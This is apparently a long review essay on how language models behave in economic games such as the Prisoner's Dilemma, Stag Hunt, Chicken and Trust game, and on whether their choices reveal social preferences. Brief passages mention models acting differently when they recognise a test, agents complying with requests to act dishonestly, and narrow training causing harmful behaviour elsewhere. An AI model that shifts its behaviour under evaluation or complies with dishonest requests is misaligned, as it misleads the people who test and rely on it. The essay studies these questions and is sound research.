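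GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, arguing that two players who reason alike will both notice that defecting dominates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, with cooperation peaking at 70% when the score was 80% and falling to zero at higher scores. Its published answers at 80% include both the argument that a similar partner makes cooperation the better choice and the argument that both players will defect. Both arguments get stronger as the partner becomes more similar, so the score alone doesn't determine whether the model cooperates.

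The researchers also had another language model label the justifications in the written reasoning. Concern for the model's own payoff was prominent throughout, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. This fits a self-interested calculation in which similarity raises the expected return from cooperating. But the result is unsurprising because the prompt had told the models to pursue their own points.

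### Similarity in other games

Kundu and colleagues used a Stag Hunt with R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3. Most models already hunted stag often when the prompt didn't mention similarity, so high similarity scores had little room to increase stag hunting, but low scores reduced it. If the score is the chance that the partner makes the same choice, stag has an expected payoff of 5 times the score and hare always gives 3, so a score below 60% is a reason to hunt hare.

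But that reading of the score is questionable, because a partner who reasons differently could still decide to hunt stag. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than with no score. Even by the calculation above, a score of 70% should have encouraged it to hunt stag.

Their Chicken payoffs were the same as in the OVGU example, where each player loses 10 points in a crash. Without a similarity score, most models answered with the mixed equilibrium, which is to yield with 90% probability. The format makes this answer easier to give, because a model that has to state a probability can report the one it has calculated.

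To work out how similarity should change this, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which a player who considers switching to another strategy assumes that the partner will make the same switch with probability b. For these payoffs, each player then insists with probability

(1 − b) / (10(1 + b))

This gives 10% for unrelated players, about 8% at a similarity of 10%, about 3% at 50%, and zero for exact copies, so a low score should barely matter. But most models stopped insisting altogether at almost any score, seemingly reacting more to the mention of similarity than to the number.

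At a score of 0%, Gemma did the reverse and always insisted. The rationale was that a completely different partner wouldn't make the same move, so insisting was safe. But the partner has the same information, and if it follows the same argument, both players insist and crash, which contradicts the assumption that they would choose differently.

Similarity helped less in a three-player *public-goods game*, in which each player could keep one point or contribute it. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally among the players. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, while Gemini contributed at high rates once the similarity score reached 60%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder because, at 50% similarity, the chance that both partners match is only one in four. But the payoff doesn't require both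 to match, since each contribution gives every player half a point. If partners match with probability b and otherwise keep their point, contributing earns 0.5 + b and keeping earns 1. The threshold is still 50%, so the payoffs don't explain why these models cooperated less.

### When the similarity means nothing

When Kundu and colleagues replaced similarity scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma with equivalent difference scores ("30% different" instead of "70% similar"), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed their behavior, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating entirely. Three models, including Gemini, also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

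In another experiment, the prompt attributed the score to one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to a career questionnaire. Two of the tests used coin tosses or dice rolls made for the agents by an outside process, so the results had nothing to do with either agent. Cooperation was about as common whichever test the prompt named. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random results as uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

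The behavior at 100% is slightly justified. Two independent sequences of 100 coin tosses would match completely less than once in 10^30 attempts, so a perfect match would suggest that both came from the same source, though it wouldn't show that the agents make the same decisions. People respond to weak signals too. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment by Burger and others in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

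The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of five models and had the models play. When the score was the rate of identical answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the models' answers matched so rarely that they nearly always defected. They averaged 1.02 points, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead judged its partner's similarity from the partner's answers and explanations on the same exam, the average rose to 1.62.

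The second method gave better payoffs, but the models judged similarity poorly. They rated each other as highly similar without seeing their own answers, and reading a partner's explanation tended to raise the rating. A partner could perhaps exploit such an agent by writing plausible reasoning in a familiar style and then defecting.

Agreement on moral dilemmas or a personality test gave averages of about 1.7. Kundu and colleagues compare this with *CoopEval*'s mechanisms for sustaining cooperation and rank it below enforceable contracts but just above mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

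A partner's name is a less precise signal. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and Teplica, *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), as evidence that models change their contributions to a public good when their partner is named as the same model as themselves instead of described as another AI agent. If Za and colleagues are right that expected similarity matters more than shared identity, a name may affect choices mainly by changing the model's prediction of its partner's move.

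### Language and the size of the stakes

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in English, French, Arabic, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Native speakers translated the prompts, and the translations were checked by back-translation. The players were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all superseded by the time of the paper. Their goal was to minimise penalties, which were 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player received a penalty of 10 and the partner received none.

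The researchers used rules and a trained classifier to match each player's ten moves to one of four strategies. One of these, *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats a move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. The table shows the lowest and highest share of each strategy, first across the five languages and then across the three models.

| Strategy | Range across languages | Range across models |
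|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 28–32% | 24–34% |
| Always defect | 22–30% | 19–32% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18–23% | 16–25% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18–29% | 22–26% |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that language affects strategy about as much as the choice of model does. These figures support this only for win-stay, lose-shift. The eight-point gap in constant defection between English and Arabic would still matter to a company that deploys one agent in both languages.

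Even that gap is uncertain. Option A always meant defecting, so a model that favours the letter A more in one language than in another would appear to cooperate less in that language. The published significance tests also examine the effect of the stakes, not of the language.

The strategy labels are also ambiguous. If both players cooperate ten times, each one's moves fit constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift equally well. About a quarter of the confidently classified players received more than one label, and the analysis counted them once under each label. The tests therefore included about 3,828 entries from 2,914 players, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

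Huynh and colleagues gave half the players a cooperative personality and half a selfish one, so the shares also don't show how the models behave by default. The researchers attribute the slight lead of constant cooperation over constant defection to training that rewards helpful behavior, but the assigned personalities could have produced much of the mix of strategies.

The researchers also multiplied every penalty by 0.1 or by 10. All three models cooperated least at the lowest stakes. GPT-4o's share of constant defectors fell from about 49% at the lowest stakes to 21% at the highest, while Mistral Large's barely changed. Scaling the penalties doesn't change the best choice for a player who only wants a low average penalty. The newer models tested by Kundu and colleagues didn't react to such scaling, but they played a single round and had no assigned personality, so the difference may not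 be due to improvements in the models.

Huynh and colleagues contrast their result with a mathematical model of evolution, which predicts more defection at higher stakes. In the model, players tend to imitate others who score better, and larger payoffs make this imitation more reliable. The prediction therefore describes how strategies spread through a population, not how one player should respond to higher stakes.

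### System prompts and neutral rewording

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording the prompt changes choices in the Dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request to divide $10 with another participant and ran each ten times on eight models, all now old. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit separately. The most common result was an even split, whereas people in such experiments give away about 28% on average.

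One-line system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but longer prompts taken from commercial chatbots sometimes made a large difference. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including models from other companies, while Claude's had no clear effect. The same model may therefore divide money differently in a product than in a laboratory test without the product's prompt. The paper inconsistently lists Llama 3 70B both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.

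Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, while people tend to give a smaller share. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split under nearly every change. Each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so some of the apparent instability could come from conversion errors.

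This instability is a problem for Cox's method of separating trust from generosity, which subtracts the amount a model gives in a Dictator game from the amount it sends in the Trust game. The method requires two prompts that differ only in whether the partner can return money. If a currency abbreviation can change how much a model gives, a small difference in wording between the prompts could produce a result that looks like trust. Averaging over many versions of both prompts would reduce this risk.

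### More reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games, benefiting from others' contributions without contributing themselves. Affonso tested two models with and without a "thinking" mode, and compared DeepSeek V3 with the reasoning model R1. His results don't show a general fall in cooperation with reasoning. The figures are percentages.

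| Model | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |

Thinking made almost no difference to Claude and little to Gemini. R1 cooperated more than V3 because it cooperated more often after a defection, but the two are separately trained models, so reasoning may not be the cause. These results don't directly contradict the 2025 finding. Only three of the ten games were public-goods games, so the average could hide a fall in cooperation in those three. The standard models could also write some reasoning before answering.

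Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort in the Prisoner's Dilemma with similarity scores. At the highest level, it switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating, close to what the expected-value calculation recommends. At low effort, the change was more gradual. More reasoning therefore reduced cooperation at some scores and increased it at others. Researchers who tested only one score could have concluded that reasoning makes the model selfish or cooperative, depending on the score they chose.

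### Which changes should matter

It is useful to check whether a change to a prompt gives a player with the same goal a reason to choose differently. New payoffs or evidence about what the partner will do can give such a reason, and a sound agent should respond to them. Experimenters should worry if an agent's choices change when the options' letters are swapped, their order is changed or "BTC" is written as "Bitcoin", because these changes give no such reason.

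In the Stag Hunt experiment by DeAngelo and colleagues, renaming the options changed GPT-4o-mini's choices more than changing its partner's behavior did. Its stag rate fell by 60 points when the researchers gave the options neutral names, and rose by 38 points when its partner became much more likely to hunt stag.

Stable choices don't by themselves show that a model has taken the prompt into account. GPT-5.4 mini defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the similarity score, its wording or its source. That is correct under causal decision theory, but a model that ignored the prompt and always defected would produce the same data. The Stag Hunt and Chicken are better tests because a selfish player's best move in those games depends on what the partner does, even under causal decision theory.

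Personas and translations are harder to classify. A persona is a new instruction, so the model can reasonably follow it, but the result then describes the persona. Translation doesn't change the payoffs, but a model might take the language as a hint about who its partner is. To test this, the experimenter can ask the model to predict its partner's move in each language. If the predictions match but the choices differ, the model's expectations of its partner don't explain the difference.

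The standard also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Human subjects respond to framing, so a model that stands in for them should respond to the same framings, in the same direction and by a similar amount. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed this test when it became more generous with larger sums. An agent that spends its user's money should not be excused for responding to framing as people do, because when a change of wording leads to a bad decision, the user loses just as much whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

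## When choices count as evidence of a social preference

A model helps its partner when it hunts stag, yields in Chicken or returns money in a Trust game. To conclude that the model cares about its partner, a researcher has to assume that the model was responding to the payoffs and that a selfish player would have chosen differently. The test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what researchers claim it measures, depends on these assumptions.

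### Three ways to read a cooperative choice

The choices may reveal a disposition, whatever training process produced it. Economists study people this way. They can't observe a preference directly, so they check whether someone's choices are consistent enough for a single utility function to explain them.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran this check on four models. In one part of the study, each model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times. The value of a point to each player changed between rounds, so the amount a model had to give up to benefit the other player varied. The researchers calculated a consistency score, which is 1 if some utility function fits all 25 choices. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.999, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B 0.994, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.968. Human averages in similar experiments range from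 0.860 to 0.967.

A high consistency score is the best evidence that the models had something like a preference, but it doesn't show what a model values. A player who keeps every point and one who always gives away half are both perfectly consistent. The models could also see their earlier answers, which made it easy to keep following the same rule. When the researchers put all 25 decisions in one prompt, Llama and Qwen became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Assigning a persona left consistency unchanged but altered the models' choices in other economic games. A model can therefore act on different coherent preferences under different prompts.

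Alternatively, the model may be simulating human subjects. Its training text describes how people behave, so a cooperative move could be a guess at what a person would do. The close match between Llama-3.1-8B and the Barcelona fairgoers supports this reading, especially because Cera Palatsi and colleagues found it without giving the model a persona.

But a model that matches people in one game may fail to match them in another. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, tested models on the 11–20 game. In its usual form, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one dollar less than the other also gets a $20 bonus. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request suggests how many steps ahead the player has thought. The study found that nearly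 all the advanced methods it tried failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests across many models. The causes were hard to predict and included the prompt's language, the assigned role and the models' safeguards. The game tests strategic reasoning more than generosity, and the study first appeared in 2024, so it doesn't settle how current models would do in the Trust game. Even so, researchers should check the match with people separately for each game.

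The choice may also be an artefact of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked four models to pick from a list of options instead of writing an amount, each model's choices changed significantly in about half of the games tested. Concern for the other player should not depend on the answer format. However, the prompt can't explain every result. When Kundu and colleagues tested models with similarity scores, several changed their moves at roughly the thresholds that the payoffs imply.

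All three readings may be partly true of the same model, but they make different predictions. If a model has a stable concern for others, one weight on the partner's payoff should explain its choices in several games. If it is simulating people, its choices should also reproduce human selfishness and spite. If its choices are artefacts, they should change with the format.

### What one preference predicts in different games

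A player with w = 0.5 has a utility equal to its own payoff plus half of its partner's. In the Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, this player values joint stag at 4 + 2 = 6 and joint hare at 2 + 1 = 3. Hunting stag alone is worth 1.5, because the partner gets 3, and hunting hare alone is worth 3. The stag threshold, which is the probability of the partner hunting stag above which stag is the better choice, falls from 2/3 for a selfish player to 1.5 / (3 + 1.5) = 1/3.

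In Chicken with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, the same calculation gives utilities of 4.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 0. The yielding rate in the mixed equilibrium rises from 1/3 to 3.5 / (1 + 3.5), or 7/9.

As shown earlier, a player with a weight of one half in the Trust game sends everything as a trustor but returns nothing as a trustee. This weight therefore can't explain the behavior of a model that hunts stag readily and also returns money generously.

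Dislike of inequality is one alternative. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a utility function of this kind in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Suppose a trustee gains 1 point of utility for each dollar they hold and loses 0.6 points for each dollar of difference between the two players' payoffs. If the trustee has $15 and the trustor has $5, the trustee loses 1 point by returning a dollar but gains 1.2 because the gap shrinks by $2. The trustee therefore returns $5, which leaves both players with $10.

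The table compares the three types of player. The percentages are each player's estimate of how likely the partner is to cooperate. In the Trust game, the trustor starts with $10 and the trustee with nothing.

| Decision | Selfish | w = 0.5 | Dislikes inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (4, 0, 3, 2): hunts stag if the estimate is | above 67% | above 33% | above 58% |
| Chicken (3, 1, 5, 0): yields if the estimate is | below 33% | below 78% | above 78% |
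| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1): cooperates if the estimate is | never | below 67% | above 80% |
| Trustor who expects nothing back: sends | $0 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Trustee who received $15 after the trustor sent $5: returns | $0 | $0 | $5 |

A single choice is often uninformative. A model that thinks its partner is 90% likely to hunt stag would hunt stag too, whichever of the three types it is. To learn anything about the model's concern for others, the researcher needs to know that estimate and choose payoffs for which the types would act differently.

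Combining games also helps rule out mistaken beliefs as an explanation, because optimism about the partner makes a selfish player more cooperative in the Stag Hunt and less cooperative in Chicken. A player who thinks the partner has a 50% chance of cooperating in each game, but both hunts stag and yields, is not maximising its own average score. A player with w = 0.5 would make both choices, and so would one who cooperates automatically. The trustee's decision distinguishes these two players, because the automatic cooperator would presumably return money.

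Chicken distinguishes concern for the partner from dislike of inequality especially well. The player with w = 0.5 yields when the partner seems likely to insist, because a crash hurts them both, whereas the player who dislikes inequality would rather crash than finish four points behind. The Stag Hunt is much worse at separating them, since both are more willing to hunt stag than a selfish player.

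### How well models' choices fit together

Affonso ran all of these games with the same 25 models, so his data are well suited to looking for a preference common to the games. The most puzzling case is Llama 3.3 70B, which has a low cooperation rate (19.9%) but a high trust index (0.59).

The same preference could produce both the low cooperation rate and the high trust index, though they seem contradictory. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a player with w = 0.2 always defects in a single round. As a trustor, the same player should send everything if it expects to get back more than a sixth of the tripled amount, while a selfish trustor would need to expect more than a third. Together, the two results are therefore compatible with either mild generosity or no generosity.

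Llama's cooperation rate seems to have depended very little on the game or the partner, which is hard to reconcile with any preference about payoffs. The rate's standard deviation across matches was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. A player who cooperated with a 20% probability in each round would have a standard deviation of about 13 points across ten-round matches from chance alone. A similar insensitivity could have produced Llama's trust index.

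Among the six developers other than Meta, those whose models cooperate more on average also tend to have a higher average trust index (rank correlation 0.89). Adding Meta, whose only model was Llama 3.3 70B, lowers the correlation to 0.18. With so few developers, one unusual model can change the result this much, so neither figure is a good estimate of how closely cooperation and trust are related. A correlation across the 25 individual models would be more useful.

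Affonso also reports that more cooperative models don't demand less in bargaining, and concludes that cooperation and bargaining demands are separate dimensions of a model's behavior. In the *Nash demand game*, two players each claim part of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the claims exceed 100. If the partner claims 40, a selfish player and a player with w = 0.5 should both claim 60, because any unclaimed tokens go to nobody. We should therefore expect no relationship between cooperation and demands even if a concern for others explains the models' cooperation. The demands also come from games between the 16 cheaper models, none of which cooperated more than 57% of the time, so the data don't cover the most cooperative models.

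Affonso also looked for common factors behind behavior in all 38 games. The two largest, which he describes as prosociality and strategic competence, accounted for 24.8% and 10.1% of the variation between models. If the variation were spread evenly over the 24 possible factors, each would account for about 4%, so some tendencies extend across games. But the analysis used measures such as how varied and how consistent a model's moves were. A model that always cooperates is as consistent as one that always defects, so the largest factor may reflect predictability as much as concern for others.

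Claude Opus 4.6's choices are more informative, because it nearly always cooperated after its partner cooperated and rarely did so after its partner defected. In a single round of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, no fixed weight on the partner's points produces this pattern, since the weight would have to be above 2/3 to favor cooperating with a cooperator and below 1/4 to favor defecting against a defector. Dislike of inequality, reciprocity or a learned habit of playing tit-for-tat would fit the pattern. Self-interest could also explain the choices in the early rounds, but not in the last one. Opus therefore doesn't seem to value its partner's points unconditionally, even if it cooperates often on average.

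### What models report about their values and beliefs

Researchers can also ask models about their preferences and check the answers against their play. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a standard questionnaire on how people weigh their own outcomes against another person's. Each of its six items offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and someone else. The average division determines an angle, and a larger angle means more concern for the other person. A player with w = 0.5 would score about 37°, and a selfish player who breaks ties in the other person's favour would score about 8°. These were two of the three most common scores in the human sample.

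The models then played a *Centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player who takes it gets three quarters, and the other player gets the rest. In one version, both get nothing if neither has taken the pot after six turns. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn takes the pot immediately.

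If both players have w = 0.5 and know this about each other, they should pass twice and stop at the third turn. At the second turn, taking gives the mover 60 and the partner 20, which is worth 70 to the mover. Passing and letting the partner take at the third turn gives the mover 30 and the partner 90, which is worth 75. At the third turn, taking is worth 105 to the player who moves then, and letting the other player take next is worth 100. The weight on the other player's payoff therefore predicts both a questionnaire score and the turn at which a player stops.

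GPT-5.4 always took the pot from the third turn of the Centipede game on, much as this player would. But its questionnaire answers were self-interested when the prompt described it as a participant and listed the options in the standard order, and prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict what a participant would choose. Its play in the game could also be selfish, if it expected its partner to pass in the first two turns. A matching pattern in one game therefore does not establish that GPT-5.4 had the preference.

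Saponara and colleagues found no relationship between the models' questionnaire scores and their default play, though eight models is a small sample for detecting one. The scores also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Reversing the order of the options tended to lower the scores, although GPT-5.4's rose. Asking for a prediction instead of a choice tended to raise them, but most models' scores changed only slightly. The models could not write out their reasoning before answering, and their answers might have been steadier if they could.

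The models were better at acting on a preference the researchers assigned them. Saponara and colleagues gave each model questionnaire answers from the human sample and told it to act accordingly. On average, this reduced the difference between model and human play by 25% in the version that could end with nothing and by 36% in a version that could end with an even split. More prosocial answers generally led to more passing, as they do among people.

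This supports the simulation reading, but the match was often still poor. In the version that could end with nothing, a player who took the pot at random half the time was closer to the human data than all but two of the models. A good match also doesn't show that the model understood the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the other version, although it had failed most attempts at the comprehension test from the human experiment.

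Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' stated beliefs with their actions in the Trust game. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. Each model then played the trustor as 50 characters. They compared the ranking each model had predicted, such as which age group would send the most, with the ranking in the games it played.

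| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without hearing about the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The figures are median correlations over nine traits, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders were the same. Some of the high correlations are weak evidence. A trait with only two levels, such as whether the character is a US citizen, can only score 1 or −1, so a random guess gets a perfect score half the time. The models also greatly overestimated how much some traits mattered, at least when they predicted dollar amounts.

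Giving a model its own predictions before it played raised the correlation to 0.80 for the larger Llama and 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered Gemma's to almost zero. When the researchers supplied a slightly altered order instead, none of the models followed it closely. In a separate test with repeated rounds, most models predicted their own transfers less accurately the further ahead the round was.

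These results are a problem for simulated populations, because a researcher can't assume that a model's choices will follow the social patterns it describes. They are weaker evidence about the model's own preferences, because the beliefs were about other people. A model could be wrong about how age affects trust and still have a preference for its partner to do well.

The reasoning text that models write as they play is another kind of report. In Affonso's data, the word "fairness" appeared 4.7 times per 1,000 words for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about strategy and defection in round 10, when their moves changed. This fits the idea that their earlier cooperation was strategic. But a word count includes uses that dismiss fairness as well as those that endorse it, and a model's written reasons may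 not be what determined its move.

### Testing the rival explanations

The models' training data probably includes a lot about these games, so a cooperative answer could be recalled from it. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that Llama was repeating the Barcelona results. Its pattern of choices continued in games with payoffs that people had never played, and the other two models behaved differently despite similar training data. This is good evidence against recall of particular results, but a model could still apply a general rule from its training data, such as cooperating when the worst outcome isn't too bad.

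Llama's pattern also failed to hold in part of the new payoff range. When S and T were both below 5, its choices looked close to random. With S = 3 and T = 1, for example, a selfish player should cooperate if the partner is more than 18% likely to cooperate, and a player with w = 0.5 should do so if that probability is above 24%. The choice should usually have been clear under either preference.

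A stricter test for recall changes the story as well as the numbers. In Milgram's study of obedience, people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that disguised this study as a scenario about sleepiness and driving. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 still obeyed 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people in Milgram's study. A researcher could likewise present a Stag Hunt as two teams deciding whether to adopt a shared software standard. If the model's choices still follow the payoffs, it is probably not recalling a textbook answer about stags and hares.

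Obedience is harder to rule out, because developers train models to do what a prompt asks. A model may return money because the prompt implies that a helpful assistant would. One test is to have the model act for the trustee, who has asked it to manage the money well. A model that returned money to help its user should now keep more, while one that was concerned for the trustor or following a norm of repayment should still be inclined to return some. Instructions can strongly influence a model's choices. Affonso cites a study in which language-model agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42% for people.

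Researchers can test for role-play by changing the description of the player while keeping the game fixed. Personas have had large effects on GPT-4o-mini's stag rate and ChatGPT-4's transfers. Even without a persona, the model may decide that it is playing the role of a human participant. Researchers can therefore also ask both "what would you choose?" and "what would a typical participant choose?" If the answers always match, the model may be predicting people in both cases. Saponara and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's answers differed, which suggests that the model distinguished the two questions but leaves its own preference uncertain.

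The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Human subjects sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, so experimental economists try not to give them clues. Prompts for language models often contain obvious clues. Saponara and colleagues, for example, told their models that they were participants in a behavioral experiment. Recognising the test could shift choices in either direction, since a model might try to appear kind or to show that it knows the equilibrium. Researchers can ask the model in separate runs what it thinks the task is for, then compare its choices in versions it recognises as tests with its choices in versions it takes for ordinary work.

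A model can't use the points it earns in these games, so it sacrifices nothing by giving them up, and they don't help its partner either. Of the 12 published language-model experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment, six described none, and two described one for only some tasks. Cera Palatsi and colleagues told their models that each point was worth 10 euros, but nobody received the money.

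Choices over hypothetical payoffs can still be informative, since a model can respond to described payoffs as it would to real ones, but researchers need to test whether it does. They could give an agent a long task and let it exchange points for extra web searches or computing time that it needs to finish. An agent that shares its points when they are useless but keeps them when they affect its work has shown a preference that depends heavily on the stakes.

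### From games to other decisions

If a model has a general concern for others, changing that concern in one setting should change its behavior elsewhere. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards based on moral principles. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other two-player games, so training can produce a tendency that isn't tied to a single payoff table. But the other games closely resembled the training game, and the model may have learned a rule for games of this format rather than a concern for others that would also affect its behavior in a negotiation.

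Training a model on a narrow task can also produce harmful behavior in unrelated areas, as in work by Betley and others that Affonso cites. A developer who trains an agent to bargain harder should therefore test its behavior outside bargaining too. But these broader effects don't by themselves show that training changed a social preference, because it could instead have changed the kind of character the model tends to play.

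Looking inside the model would give more direct evidence. Researchers could search an open model for patterns of internal activity that track the partner's payoff, strengthen or weaken those patterns, and see how the model's choices change. If altering a pattern found in the Stag Hunt also changed how much the model returned in the Trust game, a common cause would be much more plausible than if the model only showed high rates of cooperation in both games.

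Economists have had a similar dispute about people. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List argued that generosity in the laboratory depends on conditions that may be absent outside it. Subjects know they are being studied, the stakes are usually small, and the people who volunteer may be unusual. Experimenters who infer a general preference from subjects' choices may therefore overestimate how kindly those subjects behave in a market.

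Critics of this view can point to games that did predict real behavior. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions* (2005), Karlan ran the Trust game with borrowers in a Peruvian lending programme. Those who returned more as trustees were less likely to default on their loans. He found no similar support for the amount sent as a measure of trust. This fits the theory fairly well, since optimism or a taste for risk can explain sending money more easily than returning it. Language models need the same kind of study, comparing their play with their later behavior in realistic purchases, negotiations or shared projects.

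Some evidence suggests that models differ in more realistic tasks. Affonso cites an experiment with shopping agents in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker for 45% of its purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it for 6%. This difference would matter to a seller, but choosing a product doesn't involve a partner whose interests conflict with the buyer's. The experiment is evidence that models have different tendencies, but it provides little evidence about whether the games measure them.

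A company that uses an agent only under the conditions it tested doesn't need to know whether the model cares about its partners. If the agent reliably keeps its side of a bargain, its partners benefit whatever the cause. Outside those conditions, the cause matters because it determines when the behavior will change. An agent that cooperates for the sake of its reputation may stop in the last round, and one that yields out of caution may refuse to yield once its partner seems weak. If the cooperation depends on the wording of the prompt, a new template could end it.

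A new version of the model could also end the cooperation. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Cooperation rose across Google's models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. By Affonso's figures, a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that cooperates about an eighth as often and defects 94% of the time instead of about 50%, so his warning that it would defect 33 times as often is mistaken. The change is still large enough to ruin a business relationship that relied on the older model's behavior.

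People might respond differently to an agent than to a person even if the two behaved identically. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how money was divided. Participants considered a division less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person did. They also considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. If a company tunes its agent to match average human generosity, the agent's partners could therefore cooperate with it less than they would with a person.
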